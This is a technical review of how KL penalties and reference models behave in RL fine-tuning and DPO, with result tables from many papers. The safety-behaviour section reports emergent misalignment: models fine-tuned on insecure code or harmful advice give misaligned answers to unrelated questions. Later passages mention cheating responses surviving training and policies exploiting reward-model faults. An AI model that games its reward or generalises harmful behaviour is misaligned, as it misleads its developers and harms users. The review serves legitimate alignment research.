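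Adding a KL penalty may not protect earlier abilities. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO's KL term did not reduce forgetting and slowed learning of new tasks. The paper attributes this to measuring divergence only on the current task, which reflects changes on earlier tasks only if the tasks are similar. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found little change when it removed the KL term from GRPO. Measuring the penalty on prompts from earlier tasks as well would address the problem more directly, if the team still has those prompts. Most of these experiments used checkable answers rather than preferences, and a learned reward could push a policy further from its starting point.

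### Safety behaviour with and without the penalty

The clearest evidence that an anchor can protect safety comes from supervised fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code or subtly harmful advice, with and without a KL penalty toward the original model. The table shows how often a judge model rated the answers misaligned.

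| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

Although the researchers computed the penalty only on the narrow training data, it reduced misaligned answers to general questions by about 90%, so in this case the protection generalised to other prompts. Each figure comes from a single run, but the effect was large for all four datasets.

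The same penalty also blocked some legitimate learning. When the model had to simplify expressions whose arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings, it solved 30% to 38% of the problems without a penalty and at most 1% with one. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with few speakers, but it lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7% when a smaller model trained on mathematics with GRPO. Kaczér and colleagues struck a better balance between preventing misalignment and allowing learning by mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data, selected because misaligned models assigned its answers low probability. This reduced general misalignment by about 95% without impairing learning of the altered arithmetic.

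Models can also stay safe after reinforcement learning with almost no penalty for drifting from the reference. Cho and colleagues found that the rate of harmful responses fell by an average of 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, but rose by 25 points after fine-tuning on worked solutions. In the models they trained themselves, β was only 0.0001 or 0.001, which would allow thousands of nats of drift, but they didn't test training without the penalty. Harmful responses also became more common in some cases after reinforcement learning. On the largest set of harmful prompts, their 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

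Keeping a model close to the reference during safety training may make the result less durable. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains models to keep a high safety reward after small later changes. Lowering β let the model move further from its starting point and keep more of its safety reward when it was later fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. A fixed reference protects behaviour the model already has, but safety training often has to add new behaviour that lasts.

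### Can the optimum itself lack variety?

Variety can disappear over many rounds, as earlier sections described. It can also disappear in a single round with a fixed reference, even if training reaches the exact optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows this from the one-round solution, in which training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β).

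When the penalty strength β is small, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, it becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely. Some of the difference in reward may be noise, so the optimal policy can give almost no probability to a response that is just as good.

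Equal rewards cause a different problem. If two correct solutions both score 1, the exponential factor in the ratio of their probabilities is 1, so the ratio stays the same at every β. A method that the starting model uses 15 times as often as another remains 15 times as common after training, even with a lower β. "Collapse" describes this case less well, because training preserves the reference's variety among correct answers.

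When a rare response has the higher reward, β determines which response dominates. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the response more likely under the reference scores 0.75, and one about 6.7 times rarer scores 1. At the optimum, the two are equally likely when β = 0.13, and the better response dominates only when β is lower. Their remedy adjusts the rewards of all sufficiently good responses so that the optimum gives them equal probability. They report that this improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

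*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every response with nonzero probability under the reference keeps nonzero probability at the optimum. That is formally true, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

Real training can lose more variety than the optimum requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that can't represent the ideal policy exactly. If β is small enough, the objective favours whichever achievable policy succeeds most often, even if it uses only one kind of solution. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a penalty. Adding one preserved some diversity when the starting model was reasonably capable, but lowered training accuracy.

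The direction of the divergence also affects which behaviours survive. *ARMOR* (2026) found that raising β reduced the reverse divergence quickly but the forward divergence much more slowly. This is consistent with reverse KL penalizing a model only slightly for abandoning a minority behaviour. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with a reverse penalty or no penalty became less likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, and that a forward penalty preserved several styles of solution.

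A forward penalty can keep a low-scoring response much more likely than a reverse penalty does. Suppose the reference gives A and B equal probability, A scores 1 and B scores 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 4.8% with a forward penalty and 0.005% with a reverse one. But a forward penalty doesn't guarantee variety, because B's probability falls to about 0.05% at β = 0.001. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that both penalties can fail to preserve a range of strategies, and that large rewards can overwhelm the forward one.

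### Preserving the reference's faults

The penalty protects harmful habits as well as useful ones, so a fault that doesn't lower the reward survives, like the cheating responses described earlier. If a fault does lower the reward, reducing its odds a hundredfold takes a reward difference of 4.6β, or 0.46 points at β = 0.1. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) found that a very strong penalty, β = 10, forced a trade-off between raising the penalised reward and making bad outputs rarer. At β = 0.1 or 1, the results were about the same as without a penalty.

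An anchor's value therefore depends on the starting model. One of the mathematics models that Cho and colleagues tested gave harmful responses to 62.6% of prompts in the largest safety set before reinforcement learning and 38.0% afterwards. A strong penalty measured on those prompts would have worked against that improvement.

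## What happens in DPO when the reference is removed, frozen or refreshed?

In DPO, the reference affects training only by changing how much each comparison counts, and it doesn't directly limit responses outside the data. This helps explain why DPO-style training can work without a reference, as long as something else controls response length. Refreshing the reference during training has often raised scores, but refreshing it very frequently has lowered them, and with noisy labels the gains have reversed in later rounds.

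### How the reference weights each comparison

A policy's margin on a comparison is the log-odds it gives the winner over the loser:

Δ = ln π(y_w|x) − ln π(y_l|x)

With Δ_θ as the margin of the policy in training and Δ_ref as the reference's, the DPO loss is −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)). Its gradient is

−β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) · ∇Δ_θ

The reference appears only in the middle factor, the weight introduced earlier, so it affects how strongly a comparison changes the policy but not in which direction. At β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to below 0.05 once the policy's margin is about 29 nats above the reference's, which is only 0.1 nats per token for a 300-token response.

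DPO's gradient weight never reaches zero. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) shows that, for a model with two responses, the margin keeps growing, but only logarithmically. At β = 0.1, training ten times longer adds about 23 nats. IPO's squared loss instead sets a target margin, which at β = 0.1 is 5 nats above the reference's. DPO's margin also stops growing if a share ε of the labels is wrong, because the opposing gradients balance at ln[(1 − ε)/ε]/β above the reference's margin. At β = 0.1 with 10% of labels wrong, that is 22 nats. All these distances are measured from the reference, so replacing it with the current policy lets the margin grow by the same amount again.

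The weight can also shrink while the policy still gives the loser a higher probability than the winner. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, measured an average reference margin of −38.6 nats for a 10.7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. At β = 0.1, a policy that has closed a gap of that size, making both responses equally likely, gets a weight of only 0.02. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this early loss of weight "premature satisfaction". They found negative reference margins on about 45% of UltraFeedback comparisons even when the reference had already been trained on preferences.

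It isn't always a fault for a model to give the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. Every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so a good model may well give a long, helpful answer a lower probability than a short, poor one. DPO's exact solution also adjusts the reference's odds by the reward, so it doesn't require every preferred response to become more likely than the rejected one.

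### Why both responses can become less likely

The loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can improve while both of them fall. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. A small training step changes them in proportion to

- winner: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l
- loser: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

When the two responses are similar, g_w·g_l is large, so lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's. Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and their dot product is 1.6. The winner's log-probability then falls by 0.6 units and the loser's by 2.4, so the margin still grows by 1.8.

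Any probability that the winner and loser lose goes to other responses. If the winner falls from 10% to 5% and the loser from 10% to 0.1%, the share of all other responses rises from 80% to 94.9%. At β = 0.1 the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.52, whether those other responses are good or nonsensical. A KL penalty on the policy's own samples, as in classic RLHF, would capture a shift towards text that is unlikely under the reference. Offline DPO doesn't capture this shift because it evaluates the reference only on responses in the dataset.

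We can also expect the preferred responses to become less likely. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the average drop in log-probability over responses sampled from the reference, and it can't be negative, so once the policy moves, responses typical of the reference must become less likely on average. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* points out that supervised training has often used the preferred responses, which makes them typical of the reference.

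The same paper demonstrates the problem with a tiny network that can produce only nine sequences. Supervised training used three of them, and preference training then used one comparison between two sequences. Across 100 runs, DPO with a fixed reference moved some probability to sequences outside the comparison. Refreshing the reference instead moved probability from those sequences to the preferred sequence.

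In full-sized models, much of the change can fall on a few tokens. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO generally lowered token probabilities, a small number of them drastically. Among common tokens, the probability of the one that ends a response fell most. A smaller β made this worse and generally led to longer responses. A limit on a whole response evidently doesn't prevent extreme changes at single tokens.

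### How closely should the policy follow a fixed reference?

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback at several values of β, using each model's starting version as its fixed reference. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The accuracy columns show the share of held-out comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

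| β | Mistral score | Mistral accuracy | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for these models, but lowering it slightly further quickly did damage. Accuracy kept rising while response quality fell, so making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones is a poor goal on its own.

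A fixed reference can be a model other than the starting one. With a better-trained Mistral model as the reference, the Mistral policy's best score rose from 16.3% to 20.3%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reference was much stronger than either Mistral model but gave a best score of only 15.4%. The Llama reference worked better for Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, and raised its best score from 10.5% to 11.2%. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2's best score was 7.9%, below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference helps only if it resembles the policy. The best β with the references that helped was 1.0, so a suitable reference allowed a much stronger penalty.

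However, a borrowed reference can cause problems if it was already trained on the same comparisons as the new policy. When Kim and colleagues trained their model on UltraFeedback, its average margin on those comparisons rose from −38.6 to 84.4 nats, probably because the model had overfitted them. A new policy trained against such a reference would have to match those extreme margins before the weights dropped to 0.5. Developers often don't know which datasets a public model was trained on.

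### Removing the reference

Deleting Δ_ref from the loss is equivalent to using a reference that gives every response the same probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the penalty then becomes an entropy bonus, which rewards variety but no longer favours fluent text. On the Mistral model, their reference-free DPO scored 12.8% and produced responses about twice as long as those from DPO at its best β, which scored 16.3%.

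SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, controls length directly. Its loss is

−log σ( β(s_w − s_l − μ) )

where s is a response's average log-probability per token and μ is a target margin. Averaging stops a response's length from dominating its score. SimPO's margins still have no upper limit, though. Xu and colleagues prove that treating a small share of labels as wrong gives them one. With that share set to 5%, their version beat a similarly smoothed DPO with a frozen reference by 2 to 6 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. They credit the absence of a reference, but their method also differs from smoothed DPO in its length averaging and target margin.

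Yuan and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and with TR-DPO, which refreshes the reference during training. They tried two learning rates and two values of β for each method they reproduced. Their method, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative, so it uses the reference only when the reference gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

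| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

SimPO beat DPO with all four models. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model it led by only 1.7 points, and on Arena-Hard it lost to DPO by 1.6. These results are compatible with the poor performance of reference-free DPO, because SimPO replaces the reference with another form of control.

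HyPO's lead came partly from using a reference already trained with SimPO and from adding a further 10 nats to the required margin. Without these two additions, HyPO kept about half of its advantage over DPO on the Llama models. Ignoring the reference when it disagrees with the label is also a drawback when labels are noisy because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, the reference may be right and the label wrong.

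### Refreshing the reference during training

TR-DPO uses the soft and hard updates described earlier, and *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* justifies them with an argument about curvature. With s = β(Δ_ref − Δ_θ), the second derivative of the loss for one comparison is

σ(s)·∇²s + σ(s)·(1 − σ(s))·∇s∇sᵀ

As the policy's margin grows, σ(s) approaches zero and both terms vanish. If early training lowered the winner's probability along with the loser's, the flat loss then does little to raise it again. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets σ(s) to 0.5 and restores the curvature.

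The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the argument is incomplete because a reset also restores the full weight of the update that lowered both probabilities. The reset helps only if the gradients of the winner and loser have changed enough by then for the winner's probability to rise.

On 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, refreshing the reference greatly improved DPO and IPO. KTO, a related method that scores good and bad responses separately, improved much less on the base model. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates. Soft updates moved the reference 80% of the way to the policy at each step, and hard updates happened every 32 steps.

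| Starting model | Method | Fixed | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3-Base | IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3-Base | KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

The fixed-reference scores come from the SimPO paper, so no single team ran both sides of the comparison. When Yuan and colleagues ran both, DPO scored higher on the base model than it does in this table, but TR-DPO still led by 7.5 points. On their Mistral models, TR-DPO led by 1.4 and 2.3 points. Another comparison from 2026 found that TR-DPO barely helped.

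Results were also mixed on Pythia, a family of open models, tested at 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared answers from DPO and TR-DPO on dialogue and summarisation, with 500 prompts per comparison. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of 12 comparisons, but only two of the gaps were larger than 8 points, roughly the gap that chance alone could produce. With KTO on the smallest model, several refresh rates did very badly. When the reference was reset every 64 steps, the model won 3% of comparisons and lost 88%.

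The best interval between resets also varied. In the summarisation sweep from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, the smallest Pythia model did best with a reset every 512 steps. The dataset and batch sizes imply a run of about 573 steps, so the reference changed only once, when nearly 90% of training was over. With a reset every 64 steps, TR-DPO won 30% of comparisons and lost 60%. Llama-3-Base did best with a reset every 32 steps, or about 14 resets per run. Intervals below 16 steps made training unstable.

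Soft updates are harder to explain, because the curvature argument doesn't account for the gap between two settings on Llama-3-Base. Moving the reference 80% of the way to the policy at every step scored 27.3%, while moving it 50% of the way scored 21.6%. At 80%, the reference is on average only a quarter of a step behind the policy, so every comparison has a weight of almost exactly 0.5 and training no longer concentrates on the ones the policy gets wrong. At 50%, the reference is still only one step behind, so the effect should be nearly the same.

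Refreshing lets the policy move further at the same β, so a fair test has to compare models at equal distances from the supervised model they started from. The TR-DPO paper did this on the smallest Pythia model by varying β for both methods. Both produced answers of similar quality near the supervised model. Further away, quality fell sooner with the fixed reference, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. In one pair of runs with equal KL divergence from the supervised model, the preferred and rejected answers in the data both stayed more likely under TR-DPO than with the fixed reference, which suggests that less probability had moved to other text.

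This is good evidence that refreshing the reference does more than weaken the penalty, although it is based on GPT-4's scores for 150 provocative prompts. As with the two-penalty versions of PPO, the benefit must come from the path training takes.

### Refreshing between stages

A frozen reference creates a different problem when the data change during training, because the weight of each new comparison depends on how far the policy has drifted from the reference. Suppose the current policy gives two new responses equal probability. At β = 0.1, the comparison gets a weight of 0.05 if the reference favours the loser by 30 nats, and 0.95 if it favours the winner by 30 nats. The second weight is about 20 times the first, even though the current policy's probabilities are the same in both cases. This weighting helps keep the policy near its reference, but it can slow learning when the reference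 is out of date.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* argues that hard examples late in training worsen the mismatch, causing either large penalties or vanishing gradients. The test used a model that describes images and three stages of data. The table shows, for two benchmarks, how often the model described things that weren't in the image.

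| Order of data | Reference | Object HalBench, by sentence | MMHal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Fixed | 9.0% | 41.7% |
| Mixed | Refreshed | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Easy to hard | Fixed | 9.7% | 37.5% |
| Easy to hard | Refreshed | 7.0% | 32.3% |

Refreshing the reference helped more when the data went from easy to hard, as expected from the mismatch argument. But the benchmarks have only 300 and 96 examples, and the largest improvement from refreshing was about eight examples on the first and five on the second.

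Kim and colleagues found that the order of training data matters similarly for text. Their method, stepwise DPO (sDPO), splits a dataset into parts and uses the model trained on each part as the reference and starting point for the next. They trained first on about 12,000 easier comparisons and then on 60,000 harder ones. The average score on four benchmarks was 74.3, compared with 72.7 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. When they split the data at random, sDPO scored 72.6, so refreshing alone gave no benefit. Training on the easier comparisons first had raised the reference's average margin on the harder ones from −38.6 to −25.1 nats. At β = 0.1, this raises the weight of a comparison with the average margin from 0.02 to 0.08 when the policy assigns both responses equal probability.

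*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* compared fixed and updated references, with fresh responses in each round. Its models solve problems over several turns and receive messages from an external tool. Its version of DPO sums the log-probability ratios for the model's own turns and leaves out the tool's text, which the model didn't generate. The derivation is valid only if the tool's reply is fully determined by the conversation so far. Updating the reference gave better results, but it also weakened the total penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller β with a fixed reference would have done as well.

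*ATLAS* (2026) updates the reference more cautiously in long self-improvement loops, where both the policy and its dataset keep changing. After each phase, the new policy becomes the reference only if it passes a check on a random sample of that phase's data. This could stop a bad update from becoming the next reference, provided that the check detects it.

### When the latest model makes a bad reference

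*TPMM-DPO* provides the main evidence against using the latest model as the reference in every round. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own responses for three rounds at β = 0.1. A reward model labelled the comparisons, and the experimenters then flipped a share of the labels at random. The alternative reference averaged the parameters of all the models so far, including the supervised one, using weights learned from preference data. The table gives win rates against the supervised model.

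| Labels flipped | Round 1, both methods | Latest model, round 2 | Latest model, round 3 | Merged models, round 2 | Merged models, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

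Ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round with clean labels, but declined in round three when 10% of the labels were flipped. The fall of 1.8 points on 1,000 test prompts could be chance, but on prompts from another dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. The decline with 70% of labels flipped is unsurprising, because most of them marked the worse response as preferred.

The paper attributes this to the error accumulation discussed earlier. In the exact solution, however, randomly flipping 10% of labels would shrink each round's gain without reversing it. The model may instead have fitted individual wrong labels among its 12,000 comparisons.

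Error accumulation also can't fully explain why merging works, since merging was almost 7 points better in round three even with clean labels. The benefit may come partly from averaging parameters or from keeping the supervised model in the mixture. A plain average of the models reached 63.7% at 10% noise, well below the 68.4% for learned weights. A version of DPO that corrects its loss for flipped labels reached 65.9%, so correcting for noise in the loss can work better than using a plain average as the reference.

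The experiment shows that the latest model can be a worse reference than a mixture of past models. It doesn't show whether a frozen reference would have been better than either, because none of these runs kept the original reference throughout.

### Why the results differ

If an offline run moves probability to bad responses outside the dataset, no later comparison will correct it. When each round collects new responses, a bad response that has become common is likely to appear in a comparison and lose. Refreshing the reference is therefore safer with fresh data, but only if the judge is reliable. The flipped labels in *TPMM-DPO* removed that safeguard.

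The number of refreshes matters too. By the β/n rule for exact training, the total penalty in the Llama-3-Base run with 14 resets was about one-fifteenth as strong as with a fixed reference at the same β. The stepwise runs of Kim and colleagues changed the reference once, which halves the penalty. Many resets could help a model whose original β was too large by weakening the penalty, but could let the policy move too far if β was already low enough. This might explain why frequent resets helped Llama and harmed Pythia.

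Retuning β can change which method scores higher. Liu and colleagues note that ORPO, another reference-free method, had outperformed a DPO model trained at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, DPO scored 16.3% to ORPO's 14.7%. The stepwise and image experiments kept the same β when they changed the reference, so neither separates the effect of refreshing from that of a weaker penalty. TR-DPO's comparison at equal KL divergence separates them, but only for a single pass through offline data.

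## What does a fixed reference cost, and do resets recover it?

A fixed reference limits how likely training can make a response that the starting model almost never writes. Suppose one response to a prompt is correct and earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the starting model writes the correct one once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1, exact training multiplies the correct response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to only about 2%. If that policy becomes the new reference, another round at the same β multiplies the odds by the same factor and raises the probability to 99.8%.

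| Starting probability of the correct response | Fixed reference | One reset | Two resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% | 99.99% |

The ceiling exists because the penalty for always giving a response grows as that response becomes rarer under the reference. If the reference gives a response one time in a million, a policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the reference. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.4 points of reward, more than the one point the response earns.

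However, the β/n equivalence means that one reset has the same effect as halving β, so a team could remove this ceiling by keeping the original reference and training at β = 0.05 from the start. Resets are therefore worthwhile only if they speed up training or produce a better policy than a weaker penalty would. Huang and colleagues give a theoretical argument that resets speed up training, and resets led to better policies in experiments by Ackermann and colleagues.

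### How training can lose the best response

Huang and colleagues base their argument on response coverage, C, the average number of samples needed to see a best response. Hard prompts can dominate this average. If a model answers 99% of prompts correctly half the time and the other 1% correctly once in a million attempts, C is about 10,000.

Best-of-n sampling from the starting model misses the best response with probability at most C/n, so the number of samples needed to guarantee a given success rate is proportional to C. Huang and colleagues seek a similar guarantee for training, and call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the starting model's C, the complexity of the model class and 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward.

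Their collapse theorem shows that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method underlying PPO and GRPO, fails this test. The example has a single prompt. One response has reward 1 and starts at a probability of 1/6. A second has reward 1 − 3ε and starts at 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread over about 1/ε worthless responses. The policy has a separate parameter for every response, and training follows the exact gradient, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses can cause the failure. For any ε up to 1/64, any learning rate a up to 0.2 and any penalty toward the starting model, a policy that gets within ε of the best reward and stays there needs at least

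e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630·a·√ε)

steps. On the way, the probability of the best response falls to roughly e^(−1/(4√ε)), even though the average reward rises throughout that fall.

The cause is the way gradient ascent treats rare responses. Without a penalty, each step changes a response's logit, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability, by

learning rate × π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

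At the start of the example, the average reward is about 0.5. The best response's logit rises by 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.08 times the learning rate, and the second-best response's by 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.17 times. The second-best response's logit rises faster only because the model writes that response twice as often, and its growing lead makes the next step more uneven. The best response stays less than four times as likely as all the worthless responses combined, so as training drives their probability towards zero, the best response's probability falls towards zero too.

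An exact round of training would not cause coverage collapse. Whether the reference is fixed or moving, an exact round favours the best response over the second-best, however rare the best one is. The collapse therefore comes from the path that gradient ascent takes, and it does not appear in the exact solutions described earlier.

### Why the penalty acts too late

A penalty toward the starting model should help, because it adds a bonus of β·ln[π_0(y)/π(y)] to the reward of any response that has become rarer. But the final policy can end within ε of the best reward only if the penalty is weak enough, which in this example means β is at most 3ε/ln 4, or about 2.2ε.

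For ε = 0.001, that means β is at most about 0.002. If the best response's probability falls from one in six to one in 5,000, which is within the range the theorem gives, its bonus is only 0.015. The gradient multiplies that bonus by the response's probability, so at a learning rate of 0.2, a step raises the response's logit by less than a millionth. As the probability falls further, the steps get even smaller, because the bonus grows only logarithmically while the factor multiplying it shrinks in proportion to the probability.

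A weak penalty may still be much better than none. At ε = 0.001, the theorem's lower bound is about 680 steps with a penalty and about 4 × 10²⁵ without one. The actual step counts could be higher, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

The exponential delay is less damaging to ordinary training than it sounds. At ε = 0.0001, the minimum is 57 billion steps, but a policy stuck on the second-best response already scores 0.9997 out of 1, so those steps improve the score by only 0.0002. At ε = 0.01, the minimum is about one step, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

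Huang and colleagues also simulated a version in which the second-best response earned a reward of 0.8, a gap large enough to matter in practice. With a fixed reference and a penalty just weak enough to meet the target, training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. It took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and 520 with a reset every 10. Resets therefore sped up training by a factor of between 2.5 and 14, though in a problem built to show the failure.

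### The reset algorithm and its guarantee

Their remedy, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, repeats three steps. In the PPO version:

1. Make the current policy π_t the reference, and sample a batch of responses from it.
2. Take K gradient steps on expected reward minus β·KL(π ‖ π_t), reweighting the batch by π/π_t as the policy changes.
3. Use the result as the reference, sampler and starting point for the next round.

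Because the reference moves, β no longer has to shrink with ε. In the collapse example, the analysis uses β of about 1.4 instead of 0.002. This stronger penalty keeps each round's policy near both its reference and its target. The proof shows that no response becomes more than e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as under the reference, and that the target never gives a response more than e⁴ (about 55) times its current probability. Though large, these limits don't depend on ε, and they are enough to keep a response needed for the target from becoming so unlikely that its gradient vanishes.

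Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of gradient steps is then at most

C·B³/ε³

B is the largest size of the model's features multiplied by the size of the reward's parameters. The number of samples is roughly d times larger, where d is the number of features.

The rate for resets is polynomial, but the step counts are large. In the collapse example, C·B³ is about 17, which gives 17 billion steps at ε = 0.001, compared with a proven minimum of 680 for a fixed reference. Even ignoring the constants and logarithms, the guarantee for resets falls below the minimum for a fixed reference only somewhere under ε = 0.0001. The theorems establish that the two methods scale differently, but the simulation is better evidence about problems of ordinary size.

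This full guarantee applies only to softmax-linear policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(φ(x, y)·θ)

The features φ come from the pretrained model and stay frozen, so training adjusts only the weights θ. The reward must also be a weighted sum of the same features, φ(x, y)·θ*. The policy can then match each round's exact target by adding θ*/β to its weights. A full language model changes its features as it trains, and it may not be able to represent the target.

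Huang and colleagues derive the number of samples needed for more general policies with PPO's clipping. Their result assumes that every target lies within the model class and that each round's optimiser gets close to the best solution. The second assumption is hard to meet with a neural network. The result also links the clipping range to β. If rewards run from −R to R and β equals R, the range is 0.14 to 7.4. Standard PPO's upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a β of about 11R. The proof uses clipping to reduce sampling noise, and whether clipping could preserve coverage without a KL penalty remains an open question.

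The most important assumption for preference training is that the algorithm observes the true reward, r. The definition of coverage treats the responses with the highest r as best. With a learned reward model, the same theorem would guarantee efficient progress towards whatever that model scores highest. If a response wins by exploiting a fault in the model, preserving its coverage makes the exploit easier to learn. Huang and colleagues also assume that each prompt's rewards are constant, so the theorem doesn't cover win rates that change with the policy. With such win rates, replacing the reference can cause cycling.

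They extend their warning to online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses but the original model remains the reference. They argue that the squared-loss form of online DPO has the same optimum as the objective in the collapse theorem. But two methods with the same optimum can take different paths to it, and the theorem analyses only the path of REINFORCE. Online DPO also learns little about responses it rarely samples, so coverage collapse is plausible there, but it has not been proved. They do prove a guarantee for their own pairwise method, which fits differences in reward with a squared loss and resets the reference each round. The guarantee has the same dependence on C, B and ε as above.

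### ProRL: resets in long training runs

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) brought periodic resets to reasoning models in 2025. Its follow-up, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), explains that as training continues, the KL term may dominate the loss and the policy's updates shrink. To counter this, the method copies a recent version of the policy over the reference and clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

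NVIDIA started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, then trained it with GRPO on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Software scored the answers. Training consisted of eight consecutive runs and took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs.

| Subject | Gain over the starting model, in percentage points |
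|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7 |
| Programming | 13.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 54.8 |
| Science | 25.1 |
| Instruction following | 18.1 |

The gains in mathematics, science and instruction following are slightly higher in the paper's detailed results, at 15.7, 25.9 and 22.0 points. Part of the jump in logic puzzles came from formatting. The starting model consistently put its answers in a box instead of the required tags, so it failed even simple arithmetic questions.

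These gains can't be credited to resets alone. The researchers reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and often changed something else at the same time. Over the eight runs they added instruction-following data, penalised answers that didn't end properly, doubled the number of responses per problem and later lengthened the context window.

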